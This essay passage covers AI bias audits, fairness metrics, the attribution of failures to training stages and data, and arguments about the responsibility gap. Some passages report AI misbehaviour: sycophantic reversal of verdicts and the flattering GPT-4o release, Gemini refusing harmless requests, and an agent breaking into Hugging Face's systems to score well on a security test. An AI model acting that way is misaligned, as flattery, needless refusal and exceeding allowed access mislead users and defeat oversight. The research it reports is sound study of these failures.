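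Some bias affects groups that nobody thought to test. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that language models choosing between comparable items, such as products or academic papers, preferred those with descriptions written by a language model, and did so more often than people did. If the same holds for job applications, candidates who write their own could lose to those who use a chatbot. An ordinary fairness audit would not look for this because no discrimination law lists people who write their own CVs as a protected group.

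### When measures of fairness conflict

A head of testing who has found a difference between groups still has to decide whether it is unfair. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Baumann (2025) recounts in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* how the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

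In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula that shows why such results can occur together. It uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of people who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the precision, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the miss rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

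The program correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group that it flags wrongly. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the program has a precision of 70 per cent and a miss rate of 30 per cent in both groups, but half of group A reoffends and only 30 per cent of group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

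| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A law-abiding member of group A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one of group B, even though a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups. The developer could equalise the false positive rates at 20 per cent while keeping the miss rates equal, but then a flag would be right 78 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B.

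The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the program never flags anyone wrongly. It shrinks as the base rates get closer. With base rates of 50 and 48 per cent, the false positive rates would be 30 and about 28 per cent. The conflict also shrinks as the program becomes more accurate. With a precision of 90 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent, the original two groups would have false positive rates of 10 and about 4 per cent.

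Critics of the result accept the algebra, but some question the base rates, because the records usually count arrests. If police watch group A more closely, they will catch more of its offenders, and its recorded base rate will be too high. A program that looks equally precise for both groups when checked against arrests may then be less precise for group A when checked against actual crime. Obermeyer and colleagues found this kind of problem in the hospital software, which was fair to both groups by one measure when the outcome was spending but unfair by the same measure when it was illness.

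Others argue that the measures need not matter equally. The false positive rate deserves great weight when a flag keeps someone in jail, but missing a sick person is usually worse when a flag brings a visit from a nurse. Suresh and Guttag note that police may want to miss as few dangerous people as possible, while the neighbourhoods they patrol may care more about wrongful suspicion. This is the better answer because it replaces an impossible demand for equality on every measure with a decision that someone can defend.

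The deployer should take part in that decision, since it knows what will happen to the people the system flags. It should also check whether the correction harms any group. Baumann identifies cases in which a rule meant to make decisions fairer leaves some subgroups significantly worse off.

### Acceptable stages, unacceptable total

American employment guidelines use the four-fifths rule to spot possible discrimination. If one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate, that counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer must then show that its procedure is related to the job. For example, if an employer hires 10 per cent of the men who apply and 7 per cent of the women, the ratio is 70 per cent and the procedure fails the test.

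Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the retailer. It screens applicants in three stages, and each stage passes 50 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women who reach it.

| Screen | Men left | Women left | Ratio at this screen | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 500 | 450 | 90% | 90% |
| Ranking model | 250 | about 203 | 90% | 81% |
| Recruiter | 125 | about 91 | 90% | 73% |

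Each screen passes comfortably with a ratio of 90 per cent, but the combined ratio is about 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the whole process fails. Three screens with equal ratios would each need about 93 per cent for the whole process to pass. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the four-fifths rule measures final hiring outcomes, while newer auditing rules don't make clear which stage to measure. The vendors of the filter and the ranking model could each honestly report a ratio of 90 per cent. Only the retailer has the counts for all three screens, so it should multiply the ratios.

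A change of cut-off can have the same effect as an extra screen. Suppose men's scores average 60 and women's 58, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. With a cut-off of 60, half the men and 42 per cent of the women pass, so the women's pass rate is 84 per cent of the men's. If the hiring manager raises the cut-off to 70, about 16 per cent of the men and 11.5 per cent of the women pass, and the ratio falls to 73 per cent. The model hasn't changed, but a small difference in averages matters more near the top of the range. An employer with more applicants is likely to be stricter, which may be one reason why, as Sharma and Molamohammadi warn, a system that gives acceptable results with 1,000 applications a month may not do so with 10,000.

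The companies may also pursue different kinds of fairness. In Sharma and Molamohammadi's example, the parser ignores protected characteristics, the ranking model is designed to select equal shares of each group, and the employer sets its threshold to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The combined system may meet none of these standards, even though each part meets its own.

Methods of reducing bias can work against one another. In *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, Ghai (2023) tested nine methods and 50 combinations of them at different stages. On a standard income dataset, several combinations scored worse on a measure of fairness than using fewer methods did. A company that corrects for bias in its data, training and thresholds therefore has to test the corrections together.

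The four-fifths rule is a reasonable prompt for an investigation, but it is too crude to be a good definition of fairness. If a shop hires 5 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women, the women's hiring rate is 60 per cent of the men's, which fails the rule. Hiring one more woman and one fewer man would have made the rates equal. The rule also ignores how well qualified the rejected applicants were.

### Deleting the attribute, and overcorrecting

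Removing race or sex from the data, the simplest proposal, does not always prevent bias. The hospital software had no information about race and was still biased, because the problem was in the label.

Other inputs can reveal what a developer has deleted. Suppose recruiters gave mothers lower ratings in the past, and the software firm removes every candidate's sex before training a model on those ratings. The model can still learn that recruiters disliked two-year gaps and part-time work, which are more common on mothers' CVs. If it marks down everyone with a gap, many women lose points, as do some men who cared for a parent. The firm could delete the gaps as well, but it would lose information that some employers can legitimately use, and the model might find the same pattern in job titles or graduation dates. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that deleting sensitive data also fails candidates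 with disabilities, because a system can often infer a disability from other details.

Deleting attributes such as race or sex can even make a system less fair. HbA1c, a blood measurement that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, varies with ethnicity and sex. A model that cannot account for these may apply one rule that suits nobody well. A company that keeps no record of race or sex also cannot count rejections by group, so it will struggle to discover its own bias. It is better to withhold the attribute from the model if the law or the task requires it, and let the test team hold it separately.

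Attempts to correct bias can go too far. In February 2024 users of Google's Gemini asked its image generator for German soldiers from 1943 and got people of several races in Nazi-era uniforms. It also wrongly showed America's founding fathers as an ethnically diverse group. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people and began to restore the feature about six months later. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

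Google's aim was sensible, because an image generator that draws a White man whenever a user asks for a doctor repeats a stereotype. Its mistake was to apply the same correction to every request, which testers could have found with a few dozen historical prompts. The hiring models that favoured Black names may have the same problem, but it is harder to see because a rejected White applicant has no picture to post online. Companies therefore need to test for bias in both directions.

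### How much bias a determined company can remove

Even so, the bias in the face-analysis programs and the hospital software was fairly easy to reduce once somebody had measured it.

Finding bias does not always take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool that its developers tried on the hospital data. With a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, it identified which of the three labels produced the least bias. It could select only from labels that someone had already proposed, so a person still had to think of using the number of illnesses as a label.

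A task also often has more than one good model. Two models can make about the same number of mistakes overall but about different people, so a developer can train many versions and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. Doing so mostly requires more computing time. A developer who has never looked for such a model cannot claim that accuracy required the bias.

The American company Upstart, whose software helps banks decide whom to lend to, shows where such a search can stall. Its model considers education and employment as well as credit history. After civil-rights and borrowers' groups raised concerns, Upstart agreed in 2020 to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the model as an independent monitor. American lenders generally may not ask about race for such loans, so the monitor had to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. It found that the model approved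 Black applicants considerably less often than White ones, and identified alternatives that narrowed the gap.

Upstart objected that the alternatives were less accurate. According to the monitor's final report in 2024, the two sides could not agree on how to judge whether an alternative was accurate enough. Upstart's concern was legitimate, because worse forecasts lead to more loans that borrowers cannot repay, which hurts both them and the lender. But a model's measured accuracy varies a little from one sample of borrowers to the next, and a drop in accuracy smaller than that variation is a weak reason to keep a large gap in approvals.

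By then the bias was no longer hidden, and the engineers had other models to choose from. The lender still had to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Its board should write down the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before the results arrive.

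## Tracing a failure back to the stage that caused it

An engineer who knows that a gap between groups comes from the labels will not spend a month collecting more data. But finding the source of a gap can take a long time. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) recount in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* that the monitor at Upstart looked for fairer models only by trying different sets of inputs, and that the company had changed its model before the search ended.

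### What trained people guess

Black and colleagues also tested how well people can diagnose such problems by reasoning alone. The 37 participants were students in a graduate course on machine-learning ethics, and all had already taken at least one machine-learning course. They heard a 45-minute lecture, with examples, on how decisions at each stage can cause harm. They then formed small groups, picked a field such as medicine or hiring, and had 30 minutes to write down what a system in that field predicts, what harm it does, which stage causes the harm and how to fix it.

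Many had trouble with the first question. In the group on organ transplants, some students wanted to predict who should receive an organ, and others wanted to predict who would receive one. The hiring group chose to predict whether a company will hire an applicant, and a model that does this well will also copy the company's prejudices.

The groups found it even harder to link a harm to its cause. The child-welfare group suggested that a tool harmed Black communities because it recorded race too crudely, as White, Black or Other. Black and colleagues see no plausible way for this to have caused the harm. Another group blamed developers' biases. Several wrote "biased data" and proposed collecting more comprehensive data, which may be correct but is too vague for an engineer to know what to collect.

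The students had half an hour and no real system to examine, so the exercise cannot show how well engineers with access to data and logs would do. The researchers' judgement was also the only standard for a correct answer. But the students had chosen the course, so they were probably more interested in these harms than most engineers are. Black and colleagues also report similar difficulties among practitioners.

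Engineers also have few tools for tracing a failure to the stage that caused it. Black and colleagues searched about 1,000 papers on fairness, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found about 300 that dealt with a particular stage. Most concentrated on the model. Few examined whether to build a system, how to turn a real problem into a prediction, or what happens after deployment. Only 17 per cent offered a way to measure whether a given choice would cause unfairness. Most also treated one source of bias at a time, although a remedy for unrepresentative data can make a model less fair if the labels are biased too.

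Black and colleagues drafted "pipeline cards", lists of questions for each stage. The questions include whether matching records by surname loses women who changed their names when they married, and whether the program that loads the data drops names with accents. An engineer can check either in minutes, which makes these questions more useful than a general warning about biased data.

### What would have happened without a stage

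Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a way to calculate a stage's contribution in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*. They compare the finished model's score on a case with the score it would have had if training had skipped that stage's updates:

effect of stage S = γ(x, θ_K) − γ(x, θ_K(0_S))

- x is the test case, such as one CV.
- K is the number of updates in the whole of training, and θ_K is the set of weights after the last one.
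- θ_K(0_S) is the set of weights that training would have produced without the updates in stage S but with all the others.
- γ is the score. Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

The effect is positive if the stage helped and negative if it did harm. Suppose the software firm wants to know why its CV assistant leaves out a part-time job. The numbers below are invented, and the "right answer" is a summary that mentions the job.

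| Stage skipped | Probability of mentioning the job | Logarithm | Effect of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | −0.51 | |
| Pretraining | 5% | −3.00 | +2.48 |
| Training on recruiters' summaries | 70% | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Training with a penalty for length | 90% | −0.11 | −0.41 |

The length penalty did the most harm, so the firm should look at the reward first. Pretraining shows a large positive effect simply because a model without it can barely write.

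Comparisons of this kind can miss a cause when two stages produce the same fault. If the recruiters' summaries and the length penalty would each have lowered the probability to 60 per cent on its own, skipping only one changes nothing, so the comparison gives each an effect of zero. Both still count as causes by the test that Porter and colleagues use. The firm would discover their effect only by skipping both stages together.

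Retraining without a stage is the most direct way to measure its effect, but it takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the result from records kept during training. Each update moves the weights slightly. For every update in the stage, their program calculates how much later updates would have enlarged or shrunk that movement by the end of training. It then multiplies the remaining movement by the sensitivity of the final score to each weight, and adds up the results for the whole stage. Engineers do most of this work once and can then reuse it for as many test cases as they like. The method treats curved relationships as straight lines, so it works best for small changes.

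Zhang and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining models with a stage left out. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and actual effects across test cases, where 1 would mean the two rise and fall exactly together.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Recognising blonde hair in face images | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
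| Detecting toxic online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The average correlation for the digit task was also about 0.95 when it included two further tests, in which the researchers inserted an unfamiliar digit or mislabelled some of the data. These correlations measure how well the method identifies the cases that a stage helped or harmed most. They are weaker evidence that it ranks the stages correctly, because each correlation concerns a single stage.

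Another experiment tested the ranking more directly. Online comments that mention race, gender or religion are more often labelled toxic, so a model can learn to react to those words instead of to abuse. Zhang and colleagues divided the comment model's training into ten stages and estimated how much each had taught it to pick up on such words. The model picked up on them less when it was retrained without the three stages that had contributed most, and more when it was retrained without the two stages estimated to have had the opposite effect. A company could use such estimates to decide which batch of data to inspect.

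### Why early stages are hardest to judge

Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error of an estimate:

error ≤ (L/2) × D² × e^(2ηΛ(K − s))

Here D is the total size of the stage's updates, η is the largest learning rate (which controls the size of each update), Λ measures how unstable training is, and s is the stage's first update. L mainly reflects the curvature of the training loss and the score.

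The exponential factor grows with K − s, the number of updates between the start of the stage and the end of training. If 2ηΛ were 0.001, the factor would be about 2.7 for a stage that began 1,000 updates before the end and about 22,000 for one that began 10,000 updates before the end. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) likewise identifies the learning rate and the length of training as the two factors that govern this kind of error. But the formula gives only the worst case, and on the X-rays the last stage had the lowest correlation.

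Early stages are also the hardest for the firm to repeat. If it suspects that the length penalty caused the failure, it can retrain from the copy of the model saved just before that stage. Repeating the pretraining would cost far more, and another company did the original pretraining.

The estimate needs a record of the updates and of the training program's state and settings. Saving all this made training on face images take roughly three to six times as long, but added only 10 to 20 per cent to the training time when the researchers adjusted a small part of a language model. The largest model in those timing tests had 410 million parameters, and it is not yet known whether the method works on the largest models. A developer that starts from another developer's model will also rarely have the records for the earlier stages.

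The method also works poorly when a cause is spread out. Zhang and colleagues planted corrupted examples in a set of training images. Their program could pick out the corrupted batches when the examples were concentrated in a few batches, but it did much worse when every batch contained some.

### Comparing saved versions

A simpler approach is to save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and give each the same test. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models for sycophancy. In each test, the model read a short story, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict on whether the person's action was wrong, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model reversed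 the verdict when the user disagreed.

Most of these models gave in to users before post-training began, although researchers usually attribute sycophancy to post-training. At the end of the first part of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B was 24 percentage points more likely to reverse its answer when a user disagreed. After 2,000 more steps, on data that now included instructions, the increase was 59 points. In Apertus 8B, the main rise came during post-training.

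Which questions a model gave in on had a different origin, mostly post-training. For Tülu-3 8B, using the checkpoint after preference training to predict where the released model would give in removed 85 per cent of the remaining error. Using a model that another team had post-trained from the same starting point removed only 19 per cent. So "Which stage made this model sycophantic?" may have two correct answers, one for how often the model gives in and one for which questions it gives in on. A deployer also cannot assume that an audit of one model holds for another built on the same base.

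Checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared, but several things may have changed at the same time. Huang and Cai can date the rise in OLMo-3 to when the new data was added. Proving that the instructions in the data caused it would require repeating that part of training without them.

### Tracing behaviour to single documents

A stage may contain millions of documents, so the next step is to find the ones that contributed to the failure. The usual tools are influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if one document had counted slightly less in training. They compare the direction in which the document pushed the model's weights with the direction that makes the answer more likely.

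Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of this method in *Under the Influence*. They trained small language models on a full collection of text and others on the same collection without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical feature or fact. If only the model trained on the full collection had learned the feature or fact, they checked whether the method pointed to the removed sentences. For one common construction, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35 per cent mentioned both halves of the fact, and many of the others mentioned only one.

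Some of those apparent misses may be real causes. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set aside every sentence their filters recognised as directly showing a grammatical feature. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 sentences with the highest influence and retrained. Accuracy on the feature fell by a median of 12 points more than when they removed similar sentences at random. The models had only about 67 million parameters, but the result shows that a document can shape a behaviour without containing an obvious example of it. An investigator who reads only the documents that look relevant may miss most of the cause.

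Document tracing has also worked on a fault that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how OLMo 2 7B learned during preference training to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, when they came with harmless formatting instructions. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report that removing the highest-ranked training examples and retraining cut this behaviour by 63 per cent, while reversing which answer each example marked as better cut it by 78 per cent. Outsiders need access to a model's training data to do this work, and Goodfire, a separate company from the model's developer, Ai2, had it because Ai2 (2026) makes its post-training data public.

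Broad behaviours are harder to trace. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports an attempt to remove several of them by deleting the training examples that four families of methods, including variants of Goodfire's, identified as causes. Deleting those examples often worked no better than deleting examples at random, and sometimes worked worse. This is probably because thousands of ordinary examples teach a general habit, so the model still learns it from the remaining examples after the worst are deleted.

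*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effect of a group of documents can differ from the sum of their individual scores, so adding up the scores does not solve this. It cites an experiment on toxic language by Coalson and colleagues, in which dropping the highest-scoring tenth of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Dropping half reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model 21 per cent worse on a standard measure of predicting text. Penalising small clusters of words worked much better, because many of the high-scoring documents were mostly harmless.

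*DebugLM* (2026) warns that the scores used to trace documents become unstable when the data and aims of training change between stages. It proposes training a model to report which data source an answer came from, although someone would still have to check those reports.

The scores give a company good reason to question the team that ran a stage or to read a particular document, but they don't prove that removing that stage or document would fix the failure. Retraining the model without it and testing the result gives much stronger evidence, though it may not explain why the data had that effect.

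### Reconstructing one decision

A rejected applicant wants to know what happened to their own application. The retailer may have changed the cut-off, or the parser may have left a job out of the applicant's work history, and neither has anything to do with training. If the companies kept the right records, investigators can often find the cause without advanced mathematics.

Jankov and Piernot (2026) explain in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings, thresholds or later processing. The company that has to explain a decision may also depend on suppliers for part of the evidence.

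At a minimum, the retailer and its suppliers should be able to put together the following for each applicant:

- the original CV and the fields that the parser extracted from it
- the exact version of the parser and the model, with the date and time
- the full prompt, including standing instructions, and the model's settings
- any documents that the system retrieved, as they stood that day
- the model's raw output, before other software changed it
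- the cut-off and any other rules that turned the output into a decision
- the name of any human reviewer, what they saw and what they changed

All the companies should use the same case number, or nobody will be able to match the retailer's rejection to the software firm's log. CVs contain personal information, so the companies also need to restrict access to the records and delete them once the deadline for complaints has passed.

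With these records, an investigator can first run the application again unchanged. If the score is 68 again, they can correct one thing at a time. Suppose the cut-off is 70, and adding the lost job raises the score to 72, while restoring last month's prompt leaves it at 68. Then the parser's mistake caused the rejection. A language model may give slightly different scores to the same CV, so the investigator should repeat each run perhaps 20 times before drawing a conclusion.

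It may be impossible to rerun the case if the provider has retired the model, as happened with most of the models in Facchini's first audit. The companies should therefore keep the results of each step as well as the version numbers. The saved list of extracted fields would still show that the job was missing.

If the fault lies in how the model handled a long prompt, the records may not be enough to trace it. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced errors to particular words in the prompt and to the model's internal states. They first had to find the word where the answer went wrong and a replacement that corrected it, which they could do with enough confidence in only 17 to 41 per cent of failures, depending on the test.

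The developer needs its own records of each dataset version, the filters and the training settings, along with a checkpoint from the end of every stage. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and storing them costs very little compared with training the model.

### From cause to blame

Suppose the investigation shows that training on recruiters' summaries made the CV assistant leave out part-time jobs. The recruiters may have followed their instructions, and whoever wrote the instructions may have had good reason to ask for short summaries. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their scores as definitive evidence of individual fault, because a stage can reflect many earlier decisions about data, labels and equipment. Sindlinger and colleagues add that influence functions may identify the wrong data, which could lead to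 "unwarranted blame".

Data can cause harm even after a careful check. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored all 939,343 examples in a post-training dataset by how closely their effect on a model's weights resembled that of unsafe answers. Removing the top-scoring fifth made models harder to trick into harmful answers and cut the success rate of one type of attack by up to 22 per cent. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems. An engineer could have read thousands of them without finding anything objectionable. But scoring the whole dataset took only about an hour on eight processors, so many other developers could run the same check.

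Conversely, people can be careless at a stage that gets no score. Zhang and colleagues' formula measures only updates to the weights, and testing and release don't change the weights. By this measure, OpenAI's decision to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o had no effect on the model, although the managers who made that decision could have kept the model from reaching users.

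## Whether someone is always to blame for an unintended outcome

An investigator may find the stage that caused a failure and then learn that everyone who worked on that stage took reasonable care. Some philosophers think that AI will make such cases common, and that nobody will be to blame for much of the harm it causes. Their opponents reply that people chose to build, sell and use the system, so someone must be to blame for the harm.

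### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument that nobody may be to blame. It runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
2. Somebody has control over an ordinary machine. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for what happens in normal use. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. A person who burns down their house with a candle has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame goes to its maker.
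3. A machine that learns while it is in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Therefore nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be justly responsible for them.

Matthias adds that society will not give up learning machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias concludes that statistical knowledge is not enough, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, errors are still possible.

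The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth, which assumes that people can be blamed for a particular event only if they could have predicted it. We don't usually require that. We blame someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street, even though they cannot know whom they will hit. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the danger. This exception is large because many complaints about AI companies concern what they released and what they told people about it.

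The argument also fits machines that keep learning after they are sold better than most chatbots. A chatbot usually changes when its developer updates it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so the developer can test each version before releasing it.

### More than one gap

Matthias uses "responsibility" for several things at once. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate them:

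| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A government department that relies on a contractor's secret software |
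| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and are able and willing to do it | A manager who considers only a product's technical benefits |

Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that AI can widen this gap but point out that large organisations already had it because of the problem of many hands. Separating the gaps is useful because a remedy for one may not help with another. Software that explains its output might help the doctor, but it would not enable anyone to prevent the crash. A compensation fund would pay the crash victims but would not make engineers more careful.

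They also have a good answer to the third step of the argument. A commander who sends a weapon on a mission despite knowing that it is unpredictable cannot use that unpredictability as an excuse if the weapon unlawfully kills civilians.

Some harm may still be nobody's fault. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, observe that bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken proper precautions. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller would accept it for AI too if its makers had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers would then decide for everyone else how much risk is tolerable. Their objection to who sets the limit is fair, but it does not show that blameless accidents never happen.

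In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. He borrows Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who kills a child by bad luck. Though the driver did nothing wrong, it would be callous of him to shrug it off. Kiener thinks the parents may demand an answer from him because he caused the harm and had a duty to guard against it. If an autonomous lorry killed the child, many engineers, testers and managers might be in his position. This deals with the worry that nobody will have to answer to the family, but it doesn't refute Matthias's claim about blame, since Kiener's driver owes an answer without being at fault.

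Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby propose that those involved with medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect should volunteer to take some responsibility for harm they are not strictly to blame for. A hospital could do this in its contract with a patient. Without a contract, the volunteers might change their minds after harm occurs.

### Hilbert's five layers

The most direct recent challenge to the idea of a gap comes from a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in the journal *PNAS*, agrees that hardly anyone intends a harmful output. But every machine-learning system needs a goal before it can learn anything, and a person has to choose that goal. Other people then make further deliberate choices, which Hilbert sorts into five layers:

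- Layer 0, the objective. Investors and developers decide what the system will be rewarded or penalised for.
- Layer 1, training. The developer selects the data, the design of the model and the feedback it gets.
- Layer 2, deployment. The provider or deployer chooses the audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards.
- Layer 3, use. Someone types a request.
- Layer 4, care afterwards. Operators and users watch for harm and correct it.

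He asks three questions about each layer. The first, attribution, is whether the decision was the party's own conduct and how closely the party's intention matched the particular output. The second, causation, is whether the decision contributed to the harm and whether harm of that kind was foreseeable. If the behaviour emerged without anyone designing it, causation also depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The third, apportionment, is what share of responsibility each party bears, given the first two answers.

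Hilbert uses dice to explain how people can be responsible for something they did not choose. A manufacturer that makes a die with only one side knows what every roll will be, so it has chosen the outcome. A manufacturer of an ordinary die has chosen only a distribution, the set of possible results and how likely each is. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row does some damage. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01 per cent, which is about right for one chosen number. For any of the six numbers it is:

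6 × (1/6)^5 = 1/1,296, or about 0.08 per cent

If a million customers roll five times each, about 770 of them will get such a streak. The manufacturer can't predict which customers will get one, but it knows roughly how many will. It could print a warning on the box, and Hilbert thinks a clear warning might shift responsibility to a customer who keeps rolling.

A language model is like a die with very many sides. Its developer does not choose what it will tell a particular user, but does choose the data and training that make some answers more likely than others. This account of statistical knowledge is better than Matthias's because a company can use statistics to predict that errors will occur and to identify what it might do about them, even though it cannot rule out an error.

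Hilbert grades blame by what people intended and knew. Someone who aims at a harm is the most culpable, followed by someone who knows it will happen, someone who recklessly ignores the risk, and someone who should have noticed it. He applies the same reasoning to behaviour that surprises a model's makers. Before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, its operators had switched off safety controls and told it to score well on a security test. The agent found this method itself, but people had set the goal, so Hilbert still attributes the break-in to them. He would make an exception for a machine that replaced its objective with one that did not come from any human, but says that no such machine exists.

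The word "intention" promises more than it delivers here. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they choose to reach their ends. But many harmful side effects are not a means to anything. A wrong diagnosis does not help a developer reach its goal. Tracing a system back to human choices therefore produces a list of people to question, and whether any of them is at fault depends on what they could foresee and prevent. (Hilbert has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms, which he declares as a competing interest.)

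### Dividing the blame for bad medical advice

Hilbert mentions a case in which a company offers a chatbot as a health service and it answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. He says that if the harm was plainly foreseeable, the only difficulty is proof, because no single design decision can be shown to have caused it. He does not work out anyone's share of the responsibility.

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on another company's hosted model. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the chatbot tells her she can. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, and she spends a week in hospital. The model's developer had found in testing that the model got one in 50 questions about combining medicines wrong. It published this figure and warned companies using the model not to offer such advice without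 a separate check. The pharmacy already had a database of dangerous combinations but did not connect it to the chatbot. A month earlier, two customers had complained about similar answers, and nobody had replied.

| Layer | Whose decision | What they could foresee and do | Share of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Developer | It gave no credit for admitting doubt, so the model learned to guess. It could have rewarded "ask a pharmacist" | 15% |
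| Training | Developer | It knew the error rate and disclosed it, but did little to reduce it | 10% |
| Deployment | Pharmacy | It ignored the warning and left its own database unconnected | 50% |
| Use | Customer | She asked a sensible question and had no reason to distrust a pharmacy | 0% |
| Care afterwards | Pharmacy | Two complaints had described the fault, and it could have suspended the service | 25% |

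The pharmacy bears three-quarters of the blame because it had the cheapest and most reliable remedy and ignored a second chance to use it. The developer's warning counts in its favour but does not clear it, because its way of scoring answers made confident mistakes more likely in every product built on the model. If the developer had advertised the model as safe for advice about medicines, it would deserve the larger share. A customer who had deliberately tricked the chatbot into ignoring its safeguards would bear some of the blame.

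Someone else could reasonably assign the developer 15 or 35 per cent of the fault. Hilbert's questions organize the reasons, but they don't produce numbers. This fits his view that shares come from a rule for dividing fault and cannot be read off as exact probabilities.

The shares also have to add up to 100 per cent, which is a problem if nobody did anything wrong. Suppose the pharmacy had connected its database and answered every complaint, and the customer fell ill from a combination that no researcher yet knew to be dangerous. Both companies would still have made deliberate decisions at every layer, but there would be no fault to divide. The pharmacy would not deserve blame, though it might well owe her money, because it profits from the service and can spread the cost over all its customers.

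### How broad a kind of harm is

Every developer of a language model knows that it will sometimes produce false statements and that some of them will hurt people. If the kind of harm is described as "false statements that hurt people", every developer has foreseen, and is at fault for, almost every accident. If it is described as narrowly as "telling this woman that she can take ibuprofen on this Tuesday", no developer has foreseen any accident. Hilbert does not say how to choose a description between these extremes, but his requirement of a reasonable alternative design suggests a way.

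The description should be just narrow enough to point to a precaution. "Wrong advice about combining medicines" points to the database. "False statements" points to nothing in particular, except perhaps not selling the product. The next step is to ask whether the precaution was worth its cost. Say the pharmacy's chatbot answers 200,000 questions a year about combining medicines, and one wrong answer in 400 leads to a serious injury:

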